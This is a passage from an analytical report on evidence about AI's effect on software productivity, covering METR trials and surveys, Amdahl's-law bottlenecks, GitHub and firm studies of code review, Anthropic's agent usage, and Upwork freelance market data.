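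METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity. GPT-5's estimates were higher than those of staff in most of 34 comparisons. The transcripts also omit work done without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times rather than four. The method may also undercount human time, which would add to the overestimate. If a developer reads an agent's code for 20 minutes without typing, that time may not be counted, although reviewing took developers time in the first trial.

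A larger problem is that people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a small sample from one staff member, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Epoch AI likewise treats its estimate for the engineers who build Codex as an upper limit, because without AI they would have built less or built it differently.

In May METR (2026) illustrated the point with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each takes her an hour until AI halves the time for a pull request:

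| A day's work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| After AI: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 50% |

If she divides her time sensibly, the value of her work rises by between 33% and 50%. The range widens when AI has a larger effect. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the range is 67% to 200%. Estimates from transcripts are closer to the upper figure because transcripts record the work people do once they have AI. METR's reasoning also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task, and METR acknowledges that the order of the figures could reverse if they don't.

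### Asking people directly

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

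Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper, tried instead to use the amount of code to estimate the gain from AI. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than twice as much research output per person, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The first trial is a reason for caution, since developers seem to have written more code with AI while taking longer to finish.

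### Trials in which everyone has AI

Outside software, Frontier describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 organisations. Those who actively used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no wider change in how people divided their time between tasks. Giving individuals an assistant may not be enough to change work they share with colleagues.

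METR's newest trial design for software work compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

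Since everyone did the same task, participants couldn't withhold the jobs that AI helps with most, and since nobody had to work without AI, nobody had that reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot measures only the improvement from one model to the next. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure the first figure. The task also had an exact score, the script's running time, and participants didn't have years of experience with the code. Both conditions probably favor AI, compared with the maintainers' issues in the first trial.

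## From more code to more products: records from firms and markets

In METR's pilot, people with the newer model improved a script about 1.8 times as fast. A software company also has to decide what to build, review the code, release it and find users, and faster coding does little for those other jobs. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

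1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, three of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the feature takes eight hours. Here *f* is 0.3 and *s* is 3, and the gain is 1.25. Even if the coding took no time, the other work would still take seven hours, and the gain would be only 1.43.

The formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, assumes that those seven hours don't change. But a reviewer might need an extra hour to understand code that nobody on the team wrote, which would cut the gain from 1.25 to 1.11. AI could also shorten the seven hours by helping with the review.

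### From commits to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain in coding reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used internal Microsoft records to see when each started using AI tools. They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and newer agents that work alone until a task is finished.

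They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool:

| Measure | Level after adoption (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
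| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%.

The steepest drop, from lines to commits, is probably the least important. AI often writes verbose code, as METR's maintainers complained, so a developer may accept 400 lines for a single change that she would have made in 60.

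Demirer and colleagues attribute the later drops to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weight on each, doubling AI's output while human effort stays the same raises final output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

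The drop may have other causes. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much code into each one without publishing more often. Developers may also have never meant to release some of the extra code. In a survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including small internal tools and "nice-to-have" dashboards.

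Releases are also a poor measure of value, since a corrected typo can count as much as a new product. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, measuring use by ratings or downloads. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four platforms, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

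The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The data can't separate these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and a count of new apps excludes improvements to older ones. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value too, since a program that saves fifty nurses an hour a day would add very few.

The estimates for developers come from a causal design without randomisation. A developer might adopt an AI agent just as she starts a big project, and the project would explain some of the extra code. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They also found no difference in trend between adopters and their matches before adoption. The app-store figures are weaker evidence about AI's effect because they only show what changed over time. The researchers work at universities and had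 university funding, but they relied on usage data from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found more direct evidence of a bottleneck in reviewing. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

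### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

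Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change at the time. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. This is a causal design as well, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the researchers don't claim to know the exact size of the effect. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

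The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The mix of work also shifted towards new features and bug fixes. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, but the records can't show whether they did.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, long-established projects.

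The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The shares that He and colleagues report imply roughly these changes in review:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
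| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of changes that developers later *reverted*, or undid, didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since careless reviewing should let more bad changes through. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and even then they may repair it instead, especially if AI makes repairs easy. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later, after the study period. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays steady. If a company keeps reverting 2% of its changes but makes three times as many changes, it has three times as many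 to undo.

He and his colleagues also checked whether developers more often had to fix a bug soon after merging an AI-written change, and found no sign that they did. They consider this only suggestive because they couldn't see which files each fix altered.

### Anthropic's agents wait for people

At Anthropic, human attention is short outside code review too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, reports that by August 2026, agents that employees had started were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If agents worked twice as fast and people took as long as before to reply, the formula implies that sessions would finish only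 1.11 times as fast.

Employees can't read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that reading a week of their agents' output would take a person from 12 hours in marketing and communications to 424 hours in engineering and research, more than twice the number of hours in a week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor and sort the agents' work. The share of Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

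Agents that sit waiting don't necessarily mean lost output. An idle agent costs little, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Calling human attention the bottleneck may also overstate what the agents can do, since some of them are probably waiting for a person to correct their work, as researchers at OpenAI often did.

The study does include some measures of results. Salespeople closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a 5.1-fold rise in commits per engineer since December 2025. It also describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, in which the adopters added much more code after they started. Developers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code written by people. But adoption wasn't random, and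 engineers whose work best suited agents may have started first. The study's evidence on output is therefore correlational, although following the same employees over time makes it stronger than a simple comparison of users and non-users.

Anthropic sells the agents in the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the *Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives and framing because the company was expected to go public soon. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits more code isn't necessarily better code or better business.

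### Bigger freelance projects at the same hourly rate

Freelance markets show what clients will pay for. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which compared AI-related job postings with others on Upwork. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures, which adjust for the type of work and the month:

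| | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | About 52% higher |
| Advertised hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The projects are therefore larger, but an hour of work pays about the same. This fits the idea that AI leaves plenty for people to do, but the figures are correlations. Clients who ask for AI may be more ambitious or have more money. They may also be more likely to do small jobs themselves with ChatGPT and post only the large ones. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns fees on freelance work, so both benefit from the message that AI creates larger freelance projects.

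Other figures from Upwork are less encouraging. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, and a freelancer's price became a better predictor of who was hired. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%.

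That fall is consistent with the larger budgets. If the average AI-related contract fell from $175 to $152 while other contracts stayed at $100, AI-related contracts would pay 13% less than before but still 52% more than other contracts.

The data in the OpenAI–Upwork study and in Siddiq and Zhang's study end by April 2026, when the best agent completed about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These data can't show how clients have responded to the model that completed 41.3% in November.

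### Why early effects can look small

At the company with the doubling target, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI. The estimated gain was 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. If half of a firm's developers had just started using AI and the rest hadn't started, the average gain would be only about 6%, and a researcher who measured it then could conclude that AI made little difference.

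*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that programmers' output had risen by only 3.6%. The 3.6% covers programmers in general, whereas Demirer and colleagues' 180% is for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

Companies may also have to change how they work before they benefit. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, interviewees said the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces. He et al. draw a parallel with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work and trained staff. These are reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show how large the eventual gain will be.

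Early results can also be too high. The company's first developers to adopt AI were already far more productive than their colleagues, and the company paid for unlimited use of the tools. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

More time won't necessarily remove a bottleneck either. If reviewers are already overloaded, more developers using AI will send them even more code. Longer records could help distinguish a delay from a lasting limit. If delay is the main reason, the earliest adopters should start to publish more releases, and the new apps should find users after their first three months.
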